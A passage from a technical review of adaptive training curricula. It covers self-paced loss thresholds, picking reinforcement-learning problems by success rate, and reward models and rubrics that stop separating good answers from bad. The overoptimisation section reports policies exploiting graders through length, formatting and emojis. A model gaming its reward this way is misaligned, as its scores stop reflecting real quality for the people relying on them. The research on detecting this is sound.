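The term nλ doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Self-paced learning at a fixed λ therefore minimises the sum of min(L_i, λ), which is the ordinary loss with each example's loss capped at λ. For the five examples, the capped total is 3.6 at λ = 1 and 5.2 at λ = 2.

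Meng and colleagues also show that the alternating procedure never raises this total. While the weights are fixed, each selected example counts at its full loss, even if that loss climbs above λ, and each excluded example counts as λ, even if its loss drops below λ. The sum starts equal to the capped total and can never be less than it, so a training round that lowers the sum must lower the capped total by at least as much.

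Above the cap, the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. At λ = 1, an example has no effect on training whether its loss is 3 or 30. This protects the model from wrong labels, which tend to produce large losses.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, found some evidence that the threshold excludes mislabelled examples. They trained models to find security flaws in code, and measured difficulty as one minus the probability the model gave to the labelled class. Before training, they had noticed functions in one dataset that were probably mislabelled as vulnerable, and all of these ended up among the hard examples. They also inspected the ten hardest examples and found no obvious vulnerability in any of them; four were empty functions. However, they didn't report how many correctly labelled examples the threshold excluded.

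A zero gradient also lets a learner keep ignoring correct examples that it fits badly. Suppose the model is a single number, fitted to the values 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 with squared error and a cap λ of 20. If it starts at 0, the tens each have a loss of 100, so they get no weight and the estimate stays at 0. If it starts at 10, it ignores the zeros and stays at 10. The losses alone don't show whether the tens are typing errors. Ignoring them is right if they are, but if they are real, the best estimate is the mean, 4, which the method won't reach from either start until λ passes 100.

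This may explain a poor result that Meng and colleagues report. They trained classifiers on 91,223 YouTube videos, using labels that a program had assigned from the videos' titles and descriptions. When they scored only the top five videos for each concept, self-paced learning did about as well as training on all the videos (79.3% correct against 78.2%). But its mean average precision, which measures the quality of the whole ranking, was 0.414, against 0.469 for training on all the videos. The model may have learned the typical videos for each concept and left out the unusual ones.

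Performance improved when the trainers added information from outside the model. They grouped the videos by topic and gave more weight to groups whose descriptions were closest to the concept, which raised mean average precision to 0.533. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* argues more generally that self-paced learning is prone to overfitting because it can't use prior knowledge. The capped loss belongs to a wider family of robust losses, and *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) proposes remedies for their tendency to underfit.

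### Computing the solution for every threshold

Trainers usually choose λ by trying a few preset values. *GAGA* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead computes the solution for every λ in a range. It uses softer weights than the original all-or-nothing rule. In one version, an example whose loss L_i is below λ gets a weight of 1 − L_i/λ, so at λ = 2 the five examples get 0.9, 0.75, 0.55, 0.2 and 0.

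With these weights, the best parameters change smoothly as λ rises, until an example crosses the threshold or the solution changes form in some other way. GAGA follows each smooth stretch by numerically solving a differential equation, which it updates at each break. If the solution jumps at a break, GAGA retrains the model, starting from the previous solution.

Qu and colleagues tested this on small datasets after corrupting 20% or 30% of the examples. The table gives averages over 20 runs for some of the tests with 30% corruption.

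| Dataset and measure | All examples | Preset values of λ | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| mfeat-pixel, accuracy | 95.9% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| hiva agnostic, accuracy | 86.8% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| pendigits, accuracy | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| ailerons, error | 0.674 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| music, error | 0.325 | 0.219 | 0.206 |
| delta elevators, error | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.634 |

GAGA did best in all ten tests with these weights. In seven of them, though, self-paced learning with preset values had already achieved most of the improvement over training on everything. Several of GAGA's remaining gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

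GAGA finds a finished solution at each value of the threshold λ, so the trainer doesn't have to forecast how fast the learner will improve. λ then sets how much of the data to trust, and the trainer can choose it by comparing the finished models on held-out examples. But the method assumes a convex loss, as in support vector machines and lasso regression, where training with fixed example weights can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The computation for each step also grows with roughly the cube of the number of variables, which rules out large neural networks.

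### Setting the pace from measured progress

For neural networks, a trainer can set the threshold from losses measured during training. *Curriculum-Guided Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes SuperLoss, which can use a running average of the loss to separate easy from hard examples. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) computes a separate threshold for each class from the losses in the current batch.

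Such a threshold adjusts as the learner improves but doesn't necessarily admit harder examples. The average of the five losses above is 1.24, so a strict cut-off at the average would admit the first three. If training halved every loss, the cut-off would halve too and admit the same three. The method still needs another rule for when to expand the selection.

Cheng and colleagues raise the threshold steadily but adjust it using measured difficulty. The threshold first admits the easiest 10% of examples. After each epoch, it rises by an amount that depends on the average difficulty, the spread of difficulties and the share of examples already in use, and at most another 10% of the dataset can join at once. If the average difficulty falls, the formula lowers the threshold by the same amount to prevent a sudden influx of examples. But the threshold keeps rising even if the learner has stopped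 improving, so the rule still relies partly on a forecast of the learner's progress.

Self-pacing raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of Cheng and colleagues' main model from 86.6% to 89.1% on one dataset, from 65.1% to 68.6% on a second and from 41.5% to 42.9% on a third. On the second dataset accuracy fell by a point, so the higher F1 there came from flagging more code as vulnerable. They compared their method with ordinary training but not with a preset schedule, so the results don't show whether measuring progress helped.

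*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of setting the pace. Simulated agents, including a robot arm that catches a ball, trained on tasks that shifted gradually from easy ones to the intended ones. The first schedule used two preset constants, one for how long to wait before the shift began and one for how strongly to push it afterwards. The second schedule shifted the tasks only while the agent's average reward stayed above a chosen level, much as other methods select problems by success rate.

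The final rewards did not differ significantly in any of 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. But in 11 of them, the schedule based on reward, which follows the agent's progress, took fewer iterations to reach the same performance level. In one of the ball-catching tests, it took 139 iterations instead of 205.

### When the threshold rises too slowly or too fast

The learner ends up undertrained if λ rises too slowly, because it keeps training on examples it already fits. If λ rises too fast, noisy examples enter before the learner has a reliable pattern to judge them against. Qu and colleagues observed both failures in a linear regression on the music data, where error was high at both low and high values of λ. Klink and colleagues found a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning, where slow schedules wasted iterations on easy tasks and fast ones left the agent performing poorly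 at the end.

Setting λ too low is easier to fix than setting it too high, because the trainer can raise it and keep training. Once a large network has trained on a wrong label, it may memorise it. The loss on that example then falls below any threshold that would have excluded it, so lowering λ again won't remove it. The original schedule eventually admits every example, so lasting protection from wrong labels depends on stopping the rise in λ early. Qu and colleagues note that trainers mostly choose the stopping point by experience or trial and error.

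Avoiding sharp changes in the mix of examples can limit the harm from a poor forecast. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) sorted synthetic problems into fixed levels of difficulty and moved small language models through them at different speeds. When training began almost entirely on the easiest level and ended almost entirely on the hardest, performance collapsed at both very slow and very fast speeds. Moderate speeds with a broader mix at the start and end of training worked best. Self-paced learning has some of this breadth because it keeps the easy examples when it adds harder ones. It is less clear how much the pace matters in practice, because the effects of any curriculum were much weaker when Shin and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned pretrained models on real data.

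## Choosing problems of the right difficulty in reinforcement learning

Self-paced learning uses an example's loss to measure its difficulty. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the natural measure is the success rate, p_t(x), and the useful problems are those the policy currently solves some of the time.

Choosing problems in this way is a form of curriculum learning. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the approach in *Curriculum Learning*, though the idea of starting a machine on easy material is older. They hypothesised that an easy-to-hard order speeds up training and, when training could reach several different solutions, leads to a better one. Experiments with language models support the gain in speed more clearly than the gain in final quality.

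### Why half-solved problems give the strongest signal

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves a problem with probability p. The mean reward is p, so a right answer is 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one is p below it. The average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance of the reward, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is largest when the learner's probability of success, p, is 0.5, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a simple policy-gradient method, the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to this variance, provided that the effect of any single response is limited.

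GRPO behaves slightly differently because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In any group that contains both right and wrong answers, the squared advantages average 1, whatever the value of p. Difficulty therefore matters mainly through the chance of getting such a mixed group, which for eight rollouts is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. (A trainer can also restore contrast within a group by changing the grading criteria, as the next section describes.)

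Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *CurES* by limiting the KL divergence between the policies before and after a training step to δ and bounding how much the success rate p can rise. Changing p by a small amount Δ requires a KL divergence of at least about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so the gain can't exceed about √(2δp(1 − p)). The table applies the three formulas, with δ = 0.01 in the last column.

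| Success rate | Reward variance | Mixed groups of eight | Largest gain in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 99% | 7.1 points |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.188 | 90% | 6.1 points |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.090 | 57% | 4.2 points |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.020 | 15% | 2.0 points |

The values in the last two columns fall slowly as p moves away from 0.5, so a trainer doesn't need a precise estimate of p to find useful problems. All three formulas give the same value to a problem solved 25% of the time and one solved 75% of the time. They describe how much a problem can change the policy in one step, but not whether that change helps the policy with other problems.

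### How fast a list of medium problems goes out of date

In the GRPO run that Li and colleagues tracked, a training list of medium-difficulty problems would soon have become wrong if the trainer had measured success rates only once. They measured success rates on the 1,495 problems at 14 points in training and counted a problem as medium if its rate was between 0.375 and 0.625.

At the start of training, 270 problems were of medium difficulty. Of these, 59% were still medium after 100 of the 7,473 training steps, 30% after 500 steps, and 20.7% (56 problems) at the end. Of the 160 problems that were medium at the end, 104 had not been medium at the start.

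Some of this turnover is measurement noise. With 32 responses, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, and the band is only 0.25 wide. By a rough calculation, about a third of the problems in the band would fall outside it on a second measurement, even if the model had not changed. This accounts for most of the loss in the first 100 steps, but not the later losses.

The order of the problems changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between initial and final success rates, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model from educational testing explains how the band can lose all its problems while their order stays the same. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) uses this model to separate an agent's ability θ from a task's difficulty β. The probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(β − θ)).

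If training raised θ and left every β unchanged, the problems would stay in the same order of difficulty. But the medium band covers only problems whose β is within 0.51 of θ, so raising θ by slightly more than 1 would replace every problem in it. The trainer could then update every estimate by measuring only θ, the policy's ability. Li and colleagues' data fit this model only in part, since a correlation of 0.81 still allows many problems to change places in the order.

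### Reusing old rollouts

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin et al., 2026) trained on 35,512 problems with eight rollouts each, so measuring every problem again would take about 284,000 responses. It compared several ways of estimating difficulty with less compute while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, which is two rollouts in eight. Two separate measurements of the same policy differed by about 0.17, so that is roughly the lowest error possible on this test. The existing methods' errors began to grow after about 40 training steps, as the policy changed.

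DARE keeps earlier rollouts and reweights them, a technique called importance sampling. The weight of a stored response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The estimated success rate is the total weight of the correct responses divided by the total weight of all stored responses.

Suppose two of eight stored responses to a problem are right, which gives an old success rate of 25%. The current policy is 2.5 times as likely as the old one to produce each right response and half as likely to produce each wrong one. The right responses now have a total weight of 5 and the wrong ones a total weight of 3, so the new estimate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The trainer only has to calculate how probable the old responses are now, without generating new ones.

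The estimate becomes less reliable as the weights grow more unequal. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 64/14, so the eight old responses provide about as much information as 4.6 fresh ones. If the effective sample size falls below 3, DARE discards the estimate and predicts the difficulty from similar problems instead.

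On 200 test problems, DARE's estimate had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.30 for old rollouts without weights. The weights may not explain all of the difference, because DARE also predicted the difficulty of untried problems from similar ones. The unweighted method assumed a success rate of 0.5 for every untried problem, which made them all look ideal.

Reweighting also cannot reveal improvement on a problem if all eight stored responses are wrong. The estimated success rate is then zero whatever the weights, even if the policy has since learned to solve the problem. A trainer who prefers problems the policy solves about half the time will avoid this one, so no new rollout will correct the estimate.

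### Returning to neglected problems

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, dealt with this difficulty in game-playing agents. Their agent trains on many generated game levels. Each level has a score based on how badly the agent predicted its own rewards there on its last visit, which serves as a sign of how much it still has to learn. The score changes only when the agent plays the level again. The method therefore chooses levels with probability

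(1 − ρ) P_score + ρ P_stale,

where P_score favours high scores and P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level.

If two levels were last played 10 and 990 episodes ago, P_stale is 1% for the first and 99% for the second. With ρ at 0.1, the agent will choose the second level at least 9.9% of the time, however low its score. Replaying the level provides a new measurement of its score instead of a guess, but some training may go to levels that turn out to be useless.

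MoPPS, a method Zhou and colleagues tested, gives old results less weight instead. With their settings, it halves the weight of a problem's earlier results whenever new ones arrive. If the policy first solves 2 of 8 attempts and later 6 of 8, the estimated success rate is 0.57, whereas counting all attempts equally would give 0.5. MoPPS also picks each estimate at random from the range the evidence allows, so it occasionally retries a problem with a poor record.

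### Predicting difficulty from the text

A trainer can also learn which kinds of problem are hard for the current policy. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a small text model alongside the policy to predict the average reward of a group of rollouts from the problem alone. The model learns from the new groups generated at each training step. The trainer doesn't use its predictions for the first 100 steps. After that, it skips problems with a predicted success rate outside the range 0.2 to 0.8, without generating any responses to them.

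This method, DEPO, has a milder form of the same blind spot. Once filtering begins, the predictor receives no results for the problems it rejects, so it can correct a wrong rejection only through what it learns from similar problems.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, estimate a problem's difficulty partly from results on similar problems. They link problems with similar texts in a graph, sort them into 320 clusters and assume that the problems in a cluster have the same success rate. A rollout on one problem updates the estimate for its whole cluster and can change which cluster the problem belongs to. If the policy has tried a problem before, the final estimate is the average of the cluster's success rate and the problem's own past rate.

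They compared this with direct measurement during a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The error is the average per problem, and the correlation is calculated on batches of 256.

| Estimate | Error | Correlation | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured once, before training | 0.135 | 0.52 | 29.6 |
| Measured before every step | 0.055 | 0.97 | 45.3 |
| Graph-based | 0.183 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

Measuring once gave a lower error over the whole run than the graph method, but its error rose from 0.116 early in training to 0.151 late as the measurement went out of date. The graph method's error started at 0.290, when it had few rollouts to share, and fell to 0.123 by the end. The single measurement's low overall correlation probably comes from the policy's general improvement, which a measurement made before training can't reflect. In the middle and late stages taken separately, its correlation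 was about 0.86.

Predictions made without rollouts are much weaker. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks for AI agents from features of their descriptions. The rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor's data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when it included none.

### What better estimates buy

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, most selection methods reached a given accuracy sooner than random selection, but final accuracy differed little. On MATH-500, random selection ended at 67.4% and selection by reweighted rollouts at 69.8%. Asking the policy to estimate each problem's difficulty also led to 69.8%, even though the problems chosen this way had success rates hardly closer to 50% than random ones did. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the differences are too small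 to rank the methods.

The mixed-group formula makes this less surprising. If a trainer believes the policy solves a problem 50% of the time but it really solves it 75% of the time, 90% of the groups for that problem will still be mixed. A larger error produces many silent groups, which waste rollouts but, unlike stale refusal labels, don't push the policy in a wrong direction.

DEPO also seems to save computing time more than it improves ability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 39.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for ordinary GRPO, and took almost the same computing time (530 and 528 GPU-hours). The DAPO algorithm, which generates extra groups and discards those that provide no training signal, reached 39.8% but took 905 GPU-hours. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points across three training sets and was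 smallest on the set where most problems already had a suitable difficulty.

Zeng and colleagues report larger gains for CurES, which beat GRPO by 3.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 4.8 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. But CurES also changes how many rollouts each problem gets, so problem selection alone may not explain the gains.

The full DARE method likewise does more than select. It generates four rollouts for easy problems and sixteen for hard ones, gives hints taken from earlier successes on the hard ones, and slightly adjusts the reward for the length of the response. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score to 72.6%, with a gain of eight points on the hardest level. (The results for the 7-billion model are harder to use, because the paper prints the same baseline scores for it as for the smaller one.)

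It isn't clear how often DARE used its special treatment of hard problems. DARE is most likely to choose problems with a difficulty of 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues say that its way of choosing keeps easy and hard problems in training. With their published settings, however, a problem with a difficulty of 0.8, the threshold for "hard", is about five billion times less likely to be chosen than one at 0.5. Either the experiments used other settings or the policy almost never trained on problems that DARE considered hard.

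### A stale order against an up-to-date band

An accurate estimate identifies the problems that are half-solved now, but the trainer must still decide whether to stay with them or move on to harder ones. Li and colleagues tested the two decisions separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 61.4% of the GSM8K test questions correctly before training. They compared four ways of training:

- Standard GRPO used all 7,473 training problems without regard to difficulty.
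- The static order used the same problems from easiest to hardest, according to success rates measured once before training.
- The fixed medium band trained only on problems that the current policy had just solved in 3 to 5 of 8 rollouts.
- The staged run also used current rollouts, but moved through five overlapping bands, from 5 to 7 successes in 8 down to 1 to 3.

In the staged run, Li and colleagues checked the policy every 50 updates on 128 problems kept out of training. If two checks in a row showed no real improvement, they returned to the best version of the policy and started training it on the next band. The table gives test accuracy for three random seeds.

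| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.646 | 0.644 |
| Fixed medium band | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.647 | 0.645 |
| Static easy-to-hard order | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.652 |
| Staged, 2 to 4 successes in 8 | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.659 |
| Staged, one band further | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.646 | 0.641 |

The fixed band used current estimates throughout and ended no better than standard training. It reached its best accuracy after only 450 to 700 updates, compared with 7,473 steps in a standard run. But it did not save rollouts, because the trainer has to generate eight responses to a problem to determine whether it belongs in the band.

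The static order did better than the fixed band with every seed, although its estimates were badly out of date. At step 5,500, the plan's estimated average success rate for the next 500 problems was 0.40, but the policy now solved them 56% of the time. The comparison with standard GRPO is the cleanest, because both runs used the same problems for the same number of steps and only the order differed. With each seed, the static order gained about 0.8 points over standard GRPO, which is ten or eleven of the 1,319 test questions.

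The surviving rank order may explain this result. A static easy-to-hard schedule depends only on which problems are harder than others, and that ranking stayed mostly correct. Because the policy improved, problems were easier than planned by the time they came up, so the stale schedule worked like a slower version of the intended one. The fixed band, however, depends on the exact level of difficulty, and its problems never became harder relative to the policy's current ability. Li and colleagues didn't run the easy-to-hard schedule with refreshed estimates, so we don't know how much the stale estimates hurt performance.

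The evidence for the staged run is weaker than its mean suggests. It beat the static order by 3, 5 and 19 test questions with the three seeds. It also went back to its best checkpoint at every stage, which the other runs did not do, so part of its lead may come from discarding bad updates. However, the reporting put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test, but for the other three kinds of training they report the best test score seen at any point in the run, which favors lucky checkpoints. All the runs used one small model, LoRA adapters and a single set of school mathematics problems.

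Moving to the next harder band, problems with 1 to 3 successes in 8, lowered accuracy with all three seeds. The variance formula doesn't predict this, because these problems have the same reward variance as the ones with 5 to 7 successes that the staged run started with. The cause may be that rare successes get a lot of weight. When one rollout in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong rollout's is −0.38. If a weak policy reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, the update still strongly reinforces that response. Li and colleagues didn't check the responses for this.

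The mistake was easy to detect because accuracy on the held-out problems fell along with test accuracy. With the first seed, held-out accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.45. A trainer who keeps the best checkpoint would waste only the 100 extra updates.

### A target that depends on remaining capacity

Lu and colleagues change the problems instead of selecting them. In VICO, one model answers questions about images and another edits the images to make the questions easier or harder. The editing model gets the highest reward when the answering model succeeds half the time. The edits made questions harder on charts, where the answering model began with a success rate of about 0.85, and easier on photographs, where it began at about 0.21. Both success rates reached the range from 0.35 to 0.65 within a few rounds.

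They also derive a target that moves during training. Let p₀ be the success rate on the unedited image, C the model's remaining capacity to improve, and D the cost of moving images away from natural ones. They take the gain from an edited image with success rate p to be

C p(1 − p) − D(p − p₀)²,

which is largest at

p* = ½ + (D/(C + D)) × (p₀ − ½).

Suppose the model solves 90% of the unedited questions. The best target is 0.6 when C is three times as large as D, and 0.7 once C has shrunk to the size of D. As the model runs out of room to improve, the drawbacks of heavy editing outweigh what the model learns from it, so the target moves back towards the success rate on the original images.

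Lu and colleagues use the formula only for analysis. Their training keeps the target at 0.5, and they offer no way to measure C or D during a run. Accuracy on the ChartQA benchmark rose from 76.9% to a peak of 89.1% over four rounds, compared with 83.8% for GRPO on unedited charts. They see this levelling off as support for the formula, though most training runs level off eventually.

For easy images, the formula moves the target towards easier questions late in training, whereas Li and colleagues' staged run gained from moving to harder ones. The two results don't conflict, because the formula's target shifts only because of D, the penalty for editing. A trainer who selects existing problems edits nothing, so D is zero and the target is one half at every stage. That is the fixed medium band, which did no better than standard GRPO.

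## Reward models and rubrics that stop separating good answers from bad

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay, have no answer key that a program can check responses against, so the trainer needs a grader that can score any response. One option is a reward model, a language model trained on human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the model's score for the chosen response above its score for the other. Another option is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks. If a response meets criteria worth 8 of 10 possible points, its reward is 0.8.

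Reward models and rubrics can both go out of date as the policy improves. In drift, the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the grader learned from, and the scores become wrong. In saturation, all the responses come to meet the criteria, so the scores may be correct but no longer differ, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Strictly, only saturation involves an ability-relative target, because whether a criterion separates a policy's responses depends on how good the policy is. Drift doesn't, because the score a response deserves is the same whichever policy wrote it.

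### Reward-model overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration of drift. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The policies had learned to produce responses that the smaller models overrated.

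A reward model can stop separating good answers from bad because its training data are limited, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Its errors grow as the policy moves away from those data, and the policy learns to exploit features such as length, formatting and emojis. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take too much computation. The paper's method, R2M, instead feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of the reward model after each step. Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

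However, R2M collects no new human comparisons. It takes the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest and trains the reward model to rank them in that order again. The training uses current responses, but the reward model's own scores set the target. If the model already overrates long responses, the update can strengthen that bias.

### A rubric that almost every image passed

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) tracked rubric grading during training on virtual try-on, in which a model edits a photograph so that the person wears a garment from another photograph. GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of photographs and checked every item. It marked 11% of items as failed in the first five training steps, 3% around step 40, when the reward peaked, 15% around step 60, and 19% by the end.

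Ikezogwo and colleagues examined a rubric of 37 items. With that many items, a 3% failure rate would mean about one failed item per image. Nineteen of the items were generic checks, such as for duplicated limbs, and every image in the group passed them.

After the peak, the average reward fell to 0.16 below its starting value. Ikezogwo and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge, which they say gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. But the images did get somewhat worse between steps 40 and 60, when a separate weighted count of errors found by GPT-5 rose from 5.06 to 5.60. The judge's verdicts may have shifted too, because it failed a smaller share of items at the start of training, even though the untrained model's error count was higher, at 6.02. This evidence is weak, because each batch held only three pairs of photographs, so the judge's figure for the first five steps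 may rest on as few as 15 pairs.

An alternative reward, Implicit Error Counting, has the judge look for errors in five aspects of the image, such as fit and lighting, and score each one. The reward is the average score. This reward is harder to saturate than a checklist. Around step 40, when the rubric judge was passing 97% of items, the error-counting judge found at least one error in every image, and typically five.

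At step 60, the model trained with the error-counting reward had a weighted error count of 5.31, against 5.60 for the model trained with the rubric. It had worsened since step 40, when its count was 4.80. Ikezogwo and colleagues point out that its average reward stayed steady while the rubric's collapsed, but this means little because they rescale the error-counting reward around the median of each group, which keeps the average near the middle of the scale whatever the quality of the images. The log for the error-counting run also appears to end at step 60, before most of the fall in the rubric reward.

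Asking the judge to list the errors didn't work. Around step 40, it listed no errors for about a quarter of the images and as many as 26 for others, and the trained model ended up no better than the untrained one.

### Tightening and relaxing criteria

A trainer can also keep the rubric and adjust the criteria that have stopped separating responses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, call their version CoCA. For each question, it works as follows:

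1. The policy writes four responses to the question alone and four more with the rubric in its prompt.
2. A judge model checks every criterion against all eight responses.
3. If all eight meet a criterion, a model rewrites it to demand more. If none do, the model rewrites it to accept partial progress. The other criteria stay as they are.
4. The judge checks the rewritten criteria, and GRPO uses the new scores.
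5. The trainer discards the rewritten criteria, so the next visit to the question starts from the original rubric.

Suppose a rubric scores four unaided responses on criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All four meet the 5-point criterion, two meet the 3-point criterion, and none meets the 2-point criterion. As fractions of the 10 points, their rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so only the 3-point criterion separates them. If a stricter version of the 5-point criterion passes only one response from each tied pair, the rewards become 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, and all four differ.

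The responses written with the rubric show what the policy can do when told what to aim for. If only these responses meet a criterion, CoCA keeps the criterion unchanged and trains the policy to meet it without seeing the rubric. If one of these responses meets every such criterion and clearly outscores the best response written without the rubric, CoCA trains the policy to imitate the predictions it makes with that response in its prompt. Otherwise, CoCA also trains the policy on the responses written with the rubric, so that it can produce a better example later.

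Eight responses give only a rough indication of whether a criterion needs tightening. If a policy meets a criterion 80% of the time, all eight responses will meet it with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. When this happens, CoCA tightens a criterion that still separates good responses from bad. Discarding the rewritten criterion limits the effect of this error to one training step.

The table shows average scores on seven medical, scientific and psychological benchmarks. Online Rubrics is an earlier method that derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses.

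| Model | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Online Rubrics | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.4 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.1 |

Fixed rubrics produced most of the improvement, and CoCA added 2 to 3 points. Part of that added gain comes from learning from the prompted responses rather than from adjusting criteria. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with fixed rubrics and then added only the criteria adjustment, its score on the hard questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 41.9 to 46.3. Its score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, fell from 49.9 to 48.7, a difference of about eight questions. The full method scored 46.9 on the hard HealthBench questions and 52.8 on LLMEval-Med. The policy had trained on other HealthBench questions, so adjusting the criteria may mainly help with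 the kind of rubric used in training.

### Training the model that writes the rubric

CoCA uses a fixed model to rewrite individual criteria, while other methods train the rubric writer alongside the policy. EvoLM, for example, alternates 50 steps of policy training with 50 steps of rubric training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this schedule in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* and found that it didn't keep the rubrics able to tell responses apart. The share of groups in which every response got the same reward was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

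Responses in a group may get equal rewards because the rubric fails to separate them or because they are nearly identical. The RACE method measures how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. If they are alike, it leaves the group out of training. If they differ but their scores don't, it also saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training the rubric writer. When many groups have high and nearly equal scores, RACE switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer, and it switches back when the rubric writer stops improving.

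RACE's policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a better policy saturates its rubrics sooner. But RACE also adjusts its switching threshold to keep policy phases near 25 steps, so their lengths don't reflect saturation speed alone.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. When RACE switched every 50 steps instead, with nothing else changed, it averaged 71.3, so the timing of the switches seems to matter. RACE reduced saturation only modestly, and 24.5% of groups still had equal rewards.

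RACE rewards its rubric writer when a new rubric scores the saved pair of responses in the same order as the old rubric did. It gives full credit if the gap between the two scores is at least as large as before and at least 0.05. The reward is flawed when the old rubric scored the two responses equally, because a fixed tie-breaking rule then decides which one counts as better, and the rubric writer learns to prefer a response that no one has judged to be better.

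*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method that gets the direction from outside. Its rubric writer sees the policy's current responses before it writes the criteria, so it can ask about the ways in which those particular responses differ. Two rewards train it:

- The separation reward for a yes/no criterion that a share p of the responses meet is p(1 − p), which is largest when half of them meet it. The total is an average weighted by the importance of each criterion.
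- The ranking reward comes from applying the same rubric to seven other responses to the prompt, whose ranking is already known. It is higher when the rubric's scores reproduce that ranking.

The ranking reward is necessary because the separation reward doesn't depend on which responses score higher. Reversing every yes and no judgment would leave the separation reward unchanged but give the worst response the highest score.

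The table compares Qwen3-8B policies trained with different graders on four tests of open-ended writing and instruction following.

| Grader | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Reward model, 27 billion | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
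| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8 billion | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric's lead could come from seeing the responses or from training the rubric writer, so the table doesn't show how much staleness matters. A second round of training tests this more directly. After the policy had improved, one copy of the rubric writer was trained further on the improved policy's responses and another on the original policy's. The first copy became a better evaluator, while the second sometimes became worse. Both had extra training, so the difference comes from which responses they saw. The improved policy also gained more on all four tests from the updated rubric writer than from the previous one.

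### A fixed grader that stayed accurate

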